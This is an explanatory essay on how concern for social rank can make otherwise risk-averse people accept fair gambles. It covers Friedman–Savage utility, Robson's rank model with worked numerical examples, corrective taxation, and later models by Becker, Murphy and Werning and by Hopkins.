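# Concern for rank as a source of risk-seeking preferences

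## Risk aversion, fair gambles and what rank means

People who care how they rank against others may take risks that they would refuse if they cared only about their own wealth. Economists have used this idea to explain why otherwise cautious people buy lottery tickets, choose risky careers and make speculative investments. Someone who already ranks high, however, has rank to lose and may become more careful. *Status, Intertemporal Choice and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson, 2010) traces interest in such comparisons to Thorstein Veblen in 1899 and James Duesenberry in 1949. Most economic theory nevertheless continued to assume that a person's satisfaction depends only on their own consumption, and the theory of risk developed under that assumption.

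### Expected utility and the fair gamble

The standard account of choice under risk is expected utility theory, which goes back to a 1738 paper by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. It assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and values a gamble at the average of these utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. If outcome x₁ has probability p₁, outcome x₂ has probability p₂, and so on, the value of the gamble is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where u is the person's utility function.

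Economists made little use of the theory until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that it follows from a few conditions on preferences. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, sets out three. Ordering requires that a person can compare any two gambles and that the comparisons never run in a circle. Continuity requires that, if one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that mixing two gambles in the same proportion with the same third gamble does not reverse the choice between them. The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence with the example of a coin toss. If tails brings the same result whichever option a person picks, only the outcomes under heads should affect the choice. People systematically depart from these conditions, but Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, still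 described the theory as the leading economic model of choice under uncertainty.

A fair gamble is one whose average outcome equals what the person would keep by refusing it. Suppose someone owns $100,000 and can toss a coin to win or lose half of it. They would end up with either $150,000 or $50,000, which average $100,000, so the gamble is fair. If their utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, winning would add 0.41 to it and losing would subtract 0.69, so they decline. The gamble is worth the same to them as a certain $86,600, so they would pay up to $13,400 to avoid it.

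The logarithm is an example of concave utility, where each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Anyone with concave utility refuses every fair gamble. With convex utility, each extra dollar adds more than the last, and the person accepts every fair gamble. If utility were the square of wealth, the same coin toss would be worth as much as $111,800 for sure, and the person would have to be paid to turn it down. Someone whose utility is a straight line is indifferent to fair gambles. A utility function can also be concave over some range of wealth and convex elsewhere, in which case a person may accept one fair gamble and refuse another.

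### The Friedman–Savage puzzle

Real insurance and lotteries are both worse than fair. A homeowner might pay $500 a year to insure against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $300,000, an average loss of $300, and then spend $2 on a lottery ticket with average winnings of $1. Concave utility can explain the first purchase but not the second. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage examined this combination in 1948. "Offhand, it seems inconsistent", they wrote, in a passage quoted in Szpiro's *Wobbly Utility*. Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of an earlier generation, had met the same difficulty and concluded that people do not maximise utility when they face risk. Friedman and Savage thought he should instead have dropped the belief that extra money is always worth less and less.

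Their utility function is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at the top. Pryor (1976), in *The Friedman-Savage Utility Function in Cross-cultural Perspective*, illustrates this with two fair bets offered to a person on the lower concave stretch. Both carry the same possible loss. One offers a modest gain that would leave the person on the same stretch, and the person refuses it for the same reason that the owner of $100,000 refused the coin. The other offers a much larger gain, at correspondingly longer odds, that would take the person well up the convex stretch. The person accepts this bet because the utility of the prize is high enough to outweigh its small probability. Accepted bets therefore tend to resemble lottery tickets, with a likely small loss and an unlikely large gain, a pattern statisticians call positive skewness. The top concave stretch is needed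 to explain why most lotteries offer several large prizes. Without it, ticket buyers would always prefer one enormous prize with the same total value.

Friedman and Savage claimed only that people behave as if they consulted such a curve, and they asked readers to judge it by its predictions. They also interpreted its shape in terms of relative position. The two concave stretches stand for two social classes, and the convex stretch stands for the passage between them. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the last when it improves a household's position within its own class, but more than the last when it helps carry the household into a higher class. (Friedman and Savage used "convex" and "concave" the opposite way round from modern writers.) Szpiro gives the example of a workman with $30,000 who needs another $5,000 for the down payment on a house in a middle-class neighbourhood. The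 workman insures what he has, because a loss would mean poverty, and goes to the casino to try to win the other $5,000.

Buschena and Zilberman (1992), in *Risk Attitudes over Wealth under Discrete Status Levels*, turned the class story into a formal model. A person occupies one of several discrete positions, such as tenant or landowner, and more wealth raises the probability of the better one. With two positions, write U₁(w) and U₂(w) for the utility of wealth w in the lower and the higher, and H(w) for the probability of reaching the higher. Expected utility at wealth w is then (1 − H)U₁ + HU₂, and its curvature has three parts:

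(1 − H)U₁″ + HU₂″ + 2H′(U₂′ − U₁′) + H″(U₂ − U₁)

The first two terms are negative and reflect risk aversion within each position. The sign of the third depends on whether money is more useful in the higher position or the lower one. The last term is the size of the step up multiplied by the acceleration in the chance of making it. That acceleration is positive as a person approaches the threshold, and if the step is large, it can make the whole expression positive. Someone who is risk-averse within every position will then gamble near the threshold between two.

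Pryor looked for evidence of the same logic in 60 precapitalist societies. If gambling is a way to cross class lines, it should be more common where classes are further apart. The data fit this prediction, with each additional point on a five-point inequality scale associated with about a quarter of a point more on a gambling scale that ran from 0 (none reported) to 2 (economically important). Nomadic herders, for whom a bad loss could mean a herd too small to live on, gambled less. The support is weak because Pryor coded all the societies alone, chose the final variables partly by how well they fitted, and had to assume that gambling was one of the few ways to move up in class. Inequality might also be associated with gambling for reasons unrelated to moving up in class.

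### Two complaints, and the turn to relative wealth

Critics soon objected that the curve's convex stretch has to sit exactly where a society's classes divide, and that one person's taste for money doesn't explain why it should. Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, reports this usual objection that the tie between the curve and the distribution of wealth is "apparently ad hoc".

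The other complaint is that the Friedman–Savage curve is a function of absolute wealth, so its bends stay at fixed sums of money as an economy grows. If the convex stretch runs from $30,000 to $35,000 and everyone's wealth doubles, Szpiro's workman moves onto the top stretch and should stop gambling, as should everyone else who gambled for his reasons. For the same reason, poor and rich countries would need separate curves. Ray and Robson add that gambling would tend to die out even without growth, because people on the convex stretch would gamble until their wins or losses moved them onto a concave stretch, and then stop.

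Harry Markowitz, better known for portfolio theory, criticised the curve in 1952 on different grounds. It implies that a person midway between the two classes would welcome a coin toss that left them in one or the other, which Markowitz found implausible. His replacement curve has an extra bend. According to a seminar abstract from the University of Oxford, it also makes utility depend on the deviation from customary wealth instead of on wealth itself. Once people grow used to being richer, the bends shift to their new level of wealth, so they gamble and insure much as they did before.

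Friedman kept the original approach and drew a political conclusion from it. According to Ray and Robson, Friedman (1953) argued in *Choice, Chance, and the Personal Distribution of Income* that people gamble deliberately, that their gambles are therefore efficient, and that some of the inequality in society may result from free choice. That conclusion depends on the winner's gain not harming anyone else, which is doubtful if people gamble to improve their rank.

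Gregory (1980), in *Relative Wealth and Risk Taking*, a five-page note on the Friedman–Savage function, used relative wealth to let the function's bends move with society's wealth. If people value their wealth compared with other people's, general growth leaves the pattern of gambling roughly unchanged, and one theory can cover both poor and rich countries. But relative wealth can mean several things, and the choice of definition matters a good deal for risk. One definition, which Ray and Robson credit to Philip Coelho and James McClure (1998), is wealth divided by the average. Dividing by the average only changes the units, so a person whose utility is concave in that ratio still refuses fair gambles. The theorist still has to assume the convex stretch, even if it now moves with the average.

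Rank, by contrast, is the share of a comparison group that a person stands above, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Suppose five neighbours own $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. The middle neighbour stands above two of the other four and so has a rank of one half. If the richest neighbour's wealth jumps to $1 million, the middle neighbour's wealth falls from the average to a quarter of the average, but their rank stays the same. In a large population, rank is the cumulative distribution of wealth, which Robson writes as F(w). For ties, Ray and Robson adopt a convention that gives everybody a rank of one half in a perfectly equal society. Rank is useful for explaining gambles because it rises unevenly with wealth. A given gain moves a person past many others where wealth levels are close together and past few where they are far apart, and Robson obtained a convex stretch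 from that unevenness alone.

The comparison group is the set of people, firms or states against which an actor measures its rank. A doctor with $150,000 may rank near the top of a small town but near the bottom of a hospital's senior staff, and might accept a gamble when comparing with one group but refuse it when comparing with the other. Theorists usually take the group to be the whole society because this makes the mathematics easier. The group should be established from evidence about whom people compare themselves with, because a theorist who chooses it after seeing the behaviour could explain almost anything.

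### Three motives that look alike

A fund manager who trails rivals in June and then buys riskier shares might have any of three motives. One is an appetite for risk. Another is a taste for rank, which means valuing a higher place for its own sake. The third is a rank prize, which is money, power or credit awarded by order of finish, such as a bonus for the top performers. *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hopkins, 2018) shows that rank prizes can be enough to make people take risks. People who are risk-averse about both their consumption and their rewards may still accept fair gambles before a contest in which the order of performance determines the rewards.

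The remaining motive for taking risks does not depend on rivals. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have. Utility is concave over gains and convex over losses, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. A manager whose fund is down on the year is in the region of losses and may gamble to break even, regardless of how the other managers have done.

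To tell the motives apart, an observer needs a change that affects one and leaves the others alone.

| What changes | Taste for rank | Rank prize | Own past as reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others grow richer; the person's own wealth and history stay the same | Risk-taking can change | Risk-taking can change, if wealth decides the prizes | No change |
| Everyone loses the same fraction of their wealth | No change | No change, if the prizes stay the same | More gambling, to recover the loss |
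| The prize disappears; the ranking stays visible | Risk-taking persists | Risk-taking stops | No change |

The middle row assumes that being poorer does not by itself change a person's attitude to risk. With logarithmic utility, this is true for any bet whose stake is a fixed fraction of wealth.

The test in the top row cannot separate rank from a reference point when that reference point is another person's wealth instead of one's own past. Changing the distances between people's wealth without changing their order can help separate the two. If the richest of the five neighbours becomes a millionaire, no rank changes, but anyone who measures against that neighbour has fallen much further behind. Rank may also bring prizes that no contract mentions, such as better marriage partners or useful friends. Robson suggests, half-jokingly, that the taste for rank began this way, when the caveman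 with the largest mammoth won the most desirable dinner companion. An experiment with anonymous strangers who will never meet again removes most of these benefits, but perhaps not the habits people formed where the benefits were real.

The hardest case is a model in which rank concern itself produces the curve of prospect theory. Rablen (2008), in *Relativity, Rank, and the Utility of Income*, supposes that people place their income Y on a scale between a low mark L and a high mark H, so that utility is (Y − L)/(H − L). For a person of rank F, current income sets the marks at L = Y − gF and H = Y + g(1 − F), where g is a sum that grows with income. Utility then equals F, the person's rank. Rablen next adds memory by letting people keep the lowest L and the highest H from this period and the last. Someone whose income has just dropped sharply still has the old high mark and feels worse off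 than their present rank alone would imply. With memory included, changes in utility from one period to the next follow a version of the prospect-theory curve, and concern for relative income can generate the extra weight on losses. Finding that people gamble after losses therefore does not rule out rank as the motive. To test for it, an investigator needs to vary what other people have while holding each person's own history fixed.

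## How concern for wealth rank makes a cautious person gamble

Robson showed that concern for rank can lead a person to accept a fair gamble, even if they would refuse every fair gamble if their rank never changed. Everyone has the same utility function U(w, N), where w is wealth and N is rank. Utility rises with both and is concave in wealth at any fixed rank. The population is large enough for wealth to form a smooth distribution, in which F(w) is the share of people poorer than w and the density f(w) measures how crowded each level of wealth is.

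### The slope of the crowd

A gamble over wealth is also a gamble over rank, because N = F(w). The person therefore judges it by the combined function V(w) = U(w, F(w)). Let U_w stand for the utility of a little more wealth at a fixed rank, and U_N for the utility of a little more rank at a fixed wealth. An extra dollar brings its ordinary benefit and also a rise in rank, which is larger where more people stand just ahead:

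V′(w) = U_w + U_N f(w)

The person accepts small fair gambles if this slope is itself rising, which the second derivative measures:

V″(w) = U_ww + 2U_wN f(w) + U_NN f(w)² + U_N f′(w)

| Term | What it measures | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| U_ww | How fast the value of an extra dollar falls at a fixed rank | Negative |
| 2U_wN f(w) | Whether an extra dollar is worth more or less at a higher rank | Either |
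| U_NN f(w)² | Whether each step up in rank is worth more or less than the last | Either |
| U_N f′(w) | The value of rank, multiplied by the slope of the density | Positive where the crowd thickens, negative where it thins |

The density can be arbitrarily steep, and where it rises fast enough, U_N f′(w) outweighs the other terms in the formula and V is convex. If a person has more people just above them than just below, winning a bet moves them past more people than losing it would put ahead of them. If they have fewer people just above, they lose more places from a loss than they gain from a win, so concern for rank makes them more cautious than concave utility alone would.

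In the simplest version, utility is u(w) + λN, where λ is the weight on rank, and V″ reduces to u″(w) + λf′(w). Suppose the density f has a single peak, as most wealth distributions roughly do. Then V is concave at the bottom, where ordinary aversion to loss is strongest, and above the peak, where the density falls. If λ is large enough, V has a convex stretch in between. This is the Friedman–Savage curve, but the population's wealth distribution now determines where it bends.

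### A worked example

Let utility be ln w + 4N, and let wealth run from 0 to 4 with a triangular density that rises steadily to a peak at 2 and falls steadily after it. Below the peak, the density is w/4 and rank is w²/8. Above it, the density is (4 − w)/4 and rank is 1 − (4 − w)²/8. V″ is therefore 1 − 1/w² below the peak and −1 − 1/w² above it, so V is convex only between 1 and 2. Three people each consider a fair coin toss:

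| Wealth | Stake | Share of people passed by winning | Share dropped behind by losing | Change in utility from wealth | Change in utility from rank | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 5.5% | 3.9% | −0.059 | +0.031 | Refuse |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 21.9% | 15.6% | −0.059 | +0.125 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.5 | 9.4% | 15.6% | −0.014 | −0.125 | Refuse |

For the person at 1.5, the toss raises average rank by about three percentage points. With a weight of 4 on rank, this adds 0.125, more than twice what the risk to wealth subtracts. The person at 0.75 stakes the same fraction of their wealth and so faces the same reduction, but would overtake too few people by winning for the rank gain to offset it. For the person at 3, the risk to wealth and the effect on rank are both reasons to refuse.

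The person at 0.75 will still take a long shot, such as a bet with one chance in sixteen of winning 1.5 and a loss of 0.1 otherwise. The bet is fair, and a win would take them to 2.25, past more than half the population. It lowers their expected utility from wealth by 0.065 but raises their expected utility from rank by 0.071, so they accept. People outside the convex stretch can therefore gamble too, and those below it do so by taking bets that resemble lottery tickets.

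A weight of 4 is heavy, since it makes a rise of ten percentage points in rank worth as much as a 49% rise in wealth. If the weight were 1, the same rise in rank would be worth about 10.5% more wealth, V would have no convex stretch, and everyone would refuse every fair gamble. A taste for rank therefore makes people gamble only if it is strong enough, and it must be stronger when the density of people rises more slowly with wealth.

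The example also avoids the objection that Friedman and Savage tied gambling to fixed sums of money. If everyone's wealth doubles, the convex stretch moves to between 2 and 4, and so do the people who were in it before. They then accept the same bets at twice the stake.

### Why near-equality is unstable

Robson calls a distribution of wealth stable when nobody wants to take any fair gamble. A distribution with fewer people at each higher level of wealth is stable if an extra dollar is worth no more at a high rank than at a low one and each step up in rank is worth no more than the one before. Robson calls societies with this distribution pyramidal and suggests that feudal societies were typical examples.

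A nearly equal society is at the other extreme. Narrowing the triangular population to the range from 1 to 3, with the peak still at 2, makes the density four times as steep. A weight of 1 on rank is then enough to make V convex for the whole poorer half. If the range is narrower still, an even smaller weight is enough, because the density rises from zero to a higher peak over a shorter distance.

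When everyone has the same wealth, everyone has a rank of one half, and a person can gain a lot of rank by risking very little money. Someone with $100,000 might take a fair bet with a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $99. The first person to take it would very likely end up richer than everyone else. This assumes that rank is strictly ordinal, so that a lead of one dollar counts as much as a lead of a thousand. If people overlook small differences, an equal society is less fragile than Robson's model implies.

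Ray and Robson found that people keep taking fair bets until V is a straight line over the range of their gambles. If V still curved upwards anywhere, somebody could gain from another bet, and if it curved downwards across that range, the gamblers would rather keep what they have. With utility of ln w + 4N and a starting wealth of 2, the gambling stops when wealth runs from about 0.45 to 3.15. The richest then have nearly seven times as much as the poorest, although everyone began with the same wealth and tastes.

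Just over two-fifths of these people end up between 1.5 and 2.5. Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, counts the possibility of such a middle class among the main differences from models in which people care only about their own wealth. On a fixed Friedman–Savage curve, gambling empties the convex stretch. If the curve depends on rank, people in that stretch want to gamble because it is crowded, so as some of them leave, the rest lose their reason to gamble.

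Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003) prove in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status* that people reach the same final distribution of wealth from any starting distribution that fair gambles could spread out into it, even if wealth is unequal at the start. If a government redistributed wealth within this range of starting distributions, the poor would have better prospects because they would start gambling with more, but new gambling would restore the same final inequality.

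In Robson's model, people have no reason to keep gambling once wealth is stable. Ray and Robson add investment across generations, and the gambling continues. Richer families earn lower returns on each extra dollar they invest, so the wealth of different families converges. In the long run, each generation starts out equal and becomes unequal again by gambling. If returns instead rise with the amount invested, families do not converge and, at least when people care about rank alone, there is an equilibrium with no gambling. Ray and Robson's growth model also needs weaker assumptions than Robson's original model, which produces the Friedman–Savage pattern only for suitable shapes of the utility function and the wealth distribution. The growth model makes no assumption about whether each step up in rank is worth more or less than the last.

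### Who pays for a rise in rank

Everyone who began with a wealth of 2 has lower expected utility after the gambling than if nobody had gambled. The loss is equivalent to losing 7.4% of their wealth. Average rank is one half however wealth is distributed, so gambling cannot raise it and only makes people's wealth riskier. Yet no one can do better by abstaining alone, because the others' gambling has already changed the distribution.

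A single bet has the same defect. When the person at 1.5 tosses the coin, their expected gain of 0.125 from rank matches an expected loss of 0.125 shared among the people around them, which leaves only the loss of 0.059 from riskier wealth. Economists call an uncompensated effect on other people an externality. Becker and colleagues point out that this one can help others as well as harm them, because a gambler who loses raises the rank of everyone they fall behind. But concern for rank makes a bet attractive only when the gambler expects to pass more people than they fall behind, and in that case the others lose on balance.

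Robson judges the gambling in two ways. First, he adds up everyone's utility. If the starting distribution is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off, then by this standard a ban on gambling does no harm and generally helps. The would-be gamblers would still object, because the ban would make them worse off. His second test avoids weighing one person's loss against another's gain. He constructs bets that the gamblers want and that the rest of the population will supply for a small payment, then shows that a different arrangement would leave everyone better off.

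These results have an exception that depends on the sign of U_wN. Suppose that money is worth more to people of high rank, perhaps because it buys entry to clubs that admit only them. Total utility is then highest when the people at the top also have more to spend, and a society close to equality can be Pareto inefficient. Two equally rich people might both prefer to toss a coin for the higher rank and the extra money together. Ray and Robson therefore accept that there may be too little gambling as well as too much. Robson works through both signs of U_wN without estimating which is right, so the case that gambling is wasteful is strongest when the benefits of wealth and rank simply add up, as in the worked example.

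### Robson's corrective tax

Robson proposed to charge winners for the rank they take from others and to pay losers for the rank they give up. For a person who starts with wealth w₀ and ends, after tax, with w, the charge is

t(w) = ∫ (U_N f / U_w) dw, taken from w₀ to w

The numerator, U_N f, is the rate at which people lose utility as the gambler passes them. Dividing by U_w converts that loss into money. When the gambler loses, the integral is negative and they receive a subsidy. An extra dollar before tax is then worth exactly U_w to the gambler, so they weigh bets as though their rank could not change.

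Under the scheme, the person at 1.5 would keep only about 0.14 after winning 0.5 and would be about 0.17 worse off after losing 0.5, so the coin toss would no longer appeal to them. If the starting distribution is Pareto-efficient, everyone refuses every fair bet under the full tax, so the government collects almost nothing.

If people did gamble, the scheme would tend to tax the poor on average and subsidise the rich, because poorer people, where the density is rising, are too eager to gamble, and richer people, where it is falling, are too reluctant. For the person at 3, the coin toss brings a total loss of 0.139, of which only 0.014 is a loss to society as a whole. Robson suspects that rich people buy too much insurance for the same reason. He also reports the economist Ted Bergstrom's suggestion that the subsidy could explain why universities have departments of finance rather than bingo.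 State lotteries also take proportionately more from the poor, which Robson thinks may be less inappropriate than it looks.

Such a scheme would be hard to run because the tax office would have to know each person's starting wealth, the density of people at every level above and below it, and how much everyone cares about rank.

### What the result depends on

Robson assumed identical people to make the effect stand out. The formula for V″ does not depend on this assumption because it uses only one person's utility function and the distribution that person faces. If people differ, those who care most about rank gamble over the widest range. In the triangular example, where λ is the weight on rank, the convex stretch begins at 2/√λ, which is 1 when λ is 4 and two-thirds when λ is 9. However, the predictions about where a whole society settles and what it loses on the way do require shared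 tastes.

The assumption that fair gambles are freely available is more demanding. Ray and Robson imagine a competitive industry that sells them at no profit, and they count risky careers, shares and property speculation as fair gambles. Actual lotteries pay out much less than they take in. In the worked example, which puts a heavy weight on rank, nobody would buy a ticket if the seller kept more than about 10% of the takings, so the $2 ticket with average winnings of $1 would not sell. To explain the sale of such tickets, the taste for rank would have to be stronger still, or the crowd steeper. Becker and colleagues argue that people with higher incomes have access to better gambles, in business and in their choice of occupation, which often pay more than they cost on average.

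Evidence on who takes risks only partly fits Robson's model. Hopkins objects that the model puts the keenest gamblers in the middle of the distribution, whereas demand for lottery tickets in the United States is highest at low incomes. The conflict is milder than it appears, because the gamblers in the model have wealth below the peak of the density, which is itself below the median when the distribution has a long tail of rich people. But the model still predicts that the very poorest people abstain, and they do not seem to.

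Hopkins also objects to the prediction that equality increases risk-taking. In a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, Falk and colleagues found that people were more willing to take risks in countries with higher inequality. This comparison does not support the model, though it cannot refute it because countries differ in many other respects.

Both tests assume that people measure their rank against the whole nation. Noy and Sin (2020) examined how people's happiness varies with the incomes of their neighbours and coworkers, in part by following people who had to change workplaces after mass layoffs. Happiness depended mainly on ordinal rank, as Robson assumed, but rank at work mattered much more than rank in the neighbourhood.

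A survey of about 6,600 Finns in mid-career also suggests that people care more about their income rank within narrow groups than in the whole country. Metsälampi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?*, let some participants choose one group in which to learn their income rank. Of these, 45.1% chose their occupation and only 5.4% chose the nation. Many seem to have wanted the information for pay negotiations or a job search, so their choices may reflect which information is useful more than whom they envy. In the same survey, Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues, in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, assigned other participants a group at random. Learning their rank changed people's satisfaction with their income when the group was narrow, such as people with the same level of education, but had a small and statistically insignificant effect when the group was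 the whole country. Neither study tested whether people gamble to raise their rank.

The formula for V″ still holds when people compare themselves with a narrower group, with F and f now describing that group, but the prediction about who gambles can change completely. The person at 3 refuses every fair bet when they compare themselves with the whole triangular population. Suppose instead that they care only about their rank among colleagues, whose wealth runs from 2.5 to 4.5 with a peak at 3.5. They are now richer than one eighth of the group. Winning 0.5 on a coin toss would make them richer than half of it, while losing 0.5 would put them behind only that eighth, so they accept the bet. Gamblers could therefore be found at any level of national wealth, wherever someone is on the rising side of their own group's density, and data on national inequality would be a poor guide to how many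 there are.

Robson's model also assumes that people's comparison group stays fixed, which is less plausible for neighbours and colleagues than for a nation. A clerk whose risky investment pays for a house in a richer district may start comparing their wealth with that of the people there, and rank near the bottom again. If the clerk foresees this, the gamble is much less appealing.

In Harbaugh and Kornienko's *Local Status and Prospect Theory* (2000), people compare themselves with others of similar wealth, which makes them cautious about gains and willing to take risks over losses. Robson's formula suggests why. If the group clusters around a person's own wealth, its density rises up to that level and falls beyond it, so V tends to be convex below that level and concave above it. Someone at the peak gains no rank on average from a small, even coin toss and refuses it. If the same person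 then loses wealth and the rest of the group does not, they are on the rising side of the density and may gamble to regain their position.

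## Who gambles when status is bought or awarded as a prize

In Robson's model, a gambler who wins rises in rank without paying the people they overtake. Later economists modeled other ways of obtaining status. If people have to buy it, the gambling need not be wasteful. If they compete for it as a prize, the poorest people may be the most eager to gamble, rather than those approaching the middle.

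### Two people and one high position

Becker and colleagues assume that the supply of positions is fixed and that an extra dollar of consumption is worth more to someone in a high position than to someone in a low one. They start with two positions and two people with the same tastes. Suppose, for example, that consuming c thousand dollars gives a utility of √c in the low position and 2√c in the high one, and that each person starts with $100,000.

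Without a lottery, whoever takes the high position must pay the other $60,000, the amount at which neither would rather swap. The first then consumes $40,000 and the second $160,000, and each has a utility of 12.6.

Both would do better to toss a coin for the high position and pay nothing. Each would consume $100,000 and have an even chance of a utility of 20 or 10, for an expected utility of 15. They can improve on this by adding money to the prize. When both consume $100,000, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to the winner as to the loser, so before the toss each would agree to shift consumption towards the winner. They would keep shifting it until an extra dollar was worth the same to both, which happens when the winner consumes $160,000 and the loser $40,000. Each then has an expected utility of 15.8.

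The two people gamble because they cannot split the high position between them. Neither likes risk as such, and each would refuse every fair gamble if their positions were fixed. If one starts out richer, they gamble for the same two outcomes, but the richer one has better odds. If one is rich enough to afford the winner's outcome without a lottery, they don't gamble.

People would still gamble if a high position left the value of money unchanged, because they would need money to buy the position. But winners and losers would then consume the same amount. Becker and colleagues have to assume that money is worth more to people of high status to explain why those people also consume more.

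In a large society with equal incomes and no lotteries, the prices of positions would adjust until everyone was indifferent between them. Anyone with slightly more money than the rest would then buy the best position, and anyone with slightly less would take the worst. An extra dollar is worth more in the best position than in the worst, so everybody would want to gamble around the common income.

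### Why a market makes the gambling efficient

With many positions, write s for status and P(s) for the price of a position. Each further step up costs what the person buying it would just be willing to give up in consumption:

P′(s) = u_s / u_c

Here u_s is the utility of a little more status and u_c the utility of a little more consumption. This is the rate in Robson's corrective tax, expressed per unit of rank instead of per dollar of wealth. A lottery winner gets only money and still has to pay the going price for a better position. That price covers the harm to others from the winner's rise in rank, which gamblers in Robson's model don't pay for.

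Lotteries then spread incomes until an extra dollar of consumption adds the same utility in every position. A planner maximizing total utility would aim for the same condition. Starting from near-equality, such a planner would make incomes less equal, because an extra dollar adds more utility in the higher positions.

People seldom sell positions openly, but Becker and colleagues show that the same outcome follows if society ranks people by how much they own of some status good, such as gold or diamonds. The good must be in fixed supply and have little other use. If people can produce more of it, they waste labour and materials competing for ranks that a small supply would have allocated equally well. This restriction is severe, because large houses and expensive degrees also confer status and take a great deal of work to produce. When status depends directly on income rank, without any purchase,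 the harm to others returns.

Becker and colleagues also suggest why measured incomes are more unequal in the United States than in Europe. Where people buy status, their incomes must cover its price, whereas people who inherit status need income only for consumption. Their worked example supports this argument less than it seems to. Utility in the example is c^α s^β, and people spend the same fraction of their income on status at every income level. Paying for status therefore widens the dollar gap between rich and poor but doesn't change the ratio of their incomes, and the usual measures of inequality depend on ratios.

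### Families that keep growing alike

Becker and colleagues, who model a market for status, consider only one round of gambling, as does Robson. In Ray and Robson's growth model, people gamble again in every generation because families' wealth converges between rounds. For example, suppose an investment of k grows to 20√k by the next generation and every family invests the same share of its wealth. If one family starts four times as rich as another, its children are twice as rich as the other's, its grandchildren 1.4 times as rich, and its great-grandchildren 1.2 times as rich.

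If nobody gambled, people's consumption would also converge, and a tiny gain in consumption would again raise a person's rank a lot. People therefore gamble with the money they plan to spend on consumption, but not with the money they invest. Investment has diminishing returns, so investing an uncertain amount would produce less on average than investing a certain amount with the same average.

The outcome can be calculated when utility is ln c + s, where s is rank in consumption, and everybody has 100 to consume. Let a be the lowest level of consumption after the gambling and d the highest. Two conditions determine the distribution F(c). As before, gambling stops only when utility is a straight line over its range, here from a to d. The slope of the line must also equal 1/a, the value of an extra unit of consumption just below a, because a sudden increase in slope at a would tempt people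 to gamble across it. Together these give

ln c + F(c) = ln a + (c − a)/a, so F(c) = c/a − 1 − ln(c/a)

The person at the top has a rank of 1, which requires d to be 3.15 times a. Average consumption is 2.30 times a, and it must stay at 100 because the gambles are fair, so consumption runs from about 43 to about 137. Gambling lowers each person's expected utility by as much as a 3% cut in their consumption would if nobody gambled.

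Everyone in this society gambles, not just the poor or those in the middle. Ray and Robson's examples of gamblers include aspiring basketball players, restaurant owners and junior members of drug gangs, who earn about the minimum wage for a modest chance of promotion. They acknowledge that such people may simply overestimate their chances.

The resulting distribution of consumption has an unrealistic shape. In the calculation above, median consumption is 102, higher than the average of 100, whereas in real societies the average is higher than the median. Ray and Robson can correct this by assuming that each step up in rank is worth more than the last. They need that assumption only to make the distribution realistic, since people in the model gamble even without it.

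### Unequal prizes and unequal wealth

Rank always runs from 0 to 1, however equal a society becomes, but prizes can be nearly equal or very unequal. Hopkins studies how the inequality of prizes affects gambling. In his model, people receive different amounts of wealth and may gamble with it. They then divide what they have between consumption and a contest in which the biggest spender wins the best prize, the next biggest wins the next best, and so on. The prize could be social standing or a marriage partner.

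Richer people spend more on the contest, so the order of prizes follows the order of wealth. Hopkins writes S(z) for the prize that goes to a person with starting wealth z. Its slope, S′(z), measures how much better the prize becomes with a little more starting wealth:

S′(z) = g(z) / h(S(z))

The numerator g(z) is the density of people at wealth z, and the denominator h is the density of prizes at the one they can expect. If rivals are close together in wealth, a small gain carries a person past many of them. If prizes are far apart, each place gained makes a bigger difference. Both make S′ larger. Its effect on the appetite for risk appears in the curvature of utility with respect to starting wealth:

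U″(z) = U_cc + S′(z) × (U_cs − U_cc U_s / U_c)

The first term is negative and reflects ordinary aversion to risky consumption. The expression in brackets is positive, so people accept small fair gambles where S′ is large enough. This only requires the density of people to be high, whereas Robson's model requires it to increase with wealth.

Spending on the contest can make utility convex in wealth. When utility is the value of the prize plus the value of consumption, this happens if a slightly richer person must spend more than their entire extra dollar to keep their place among closely matched rivals. The richer person then consumes less than the person just below, so an additional dollar is worth more to the richer person.

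Hopkins illustrates this with the utility function c^0.4 s^0.4, where s is now the value of the prize. Wealth and prizes are spread evenly over the ranges shown.

| Range of prizes | Range of starting wealth | S′ | Who accepts small fair gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 to 5 | 0.125 | Nobody |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 to 5 | 0.2 | The poorest 36% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 5.5 | 0.16 | The poorest 9% |

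Hopkins states that nobody gambles in the last case, but his formula for U″ is still positive at the bottom. The gambling disappears only when wealth is spread a little more widely, for example between 0.3 and 5.7. He is right that wider gaps between prizes increase gambling and wider gaps in wealth reduce it.

The poorest gamble because they expect the worst prizes, so an improvement is worth a great deal to them. Hopkins calls such a person "desperate". Someone who is well off in absolute terms can also be desperate if their rivals are richer. Hopkins's gamblers bear their losses in full, unlike a firm near bankruptcy, which gambles because its creditors will bear part of any loss.

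Hopkins proves that the poorest will gamble if wealth and prizes have the same distribution and people value consumption and prizes symmetrically. They may refuse if wealth is much more unequal than the prizes. His general results on inequality apply only to people near the bottom. Wider prize gaps make everyone spend more on the contest, which leaves them less to consume and can make those higher up more cautious.

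Near-equality can be stable in this model, unlike in the earlier ones. Hopkins gives an example in which average wealth is 0.5. If prizes run from 0.1 to 0.9, people start to gamble when wealth is spread over a narrower range than about 0.06 to 0.94. If prizes run only from 0.4 to 0.6, wealth can be as equal as 0.33 to 0.67 without anyone wanting to gamble. Redistribution could therefore reduce final inequality in Hopkins's account, unlike in that of Becker and colleagues, if the prizes also became more equal.

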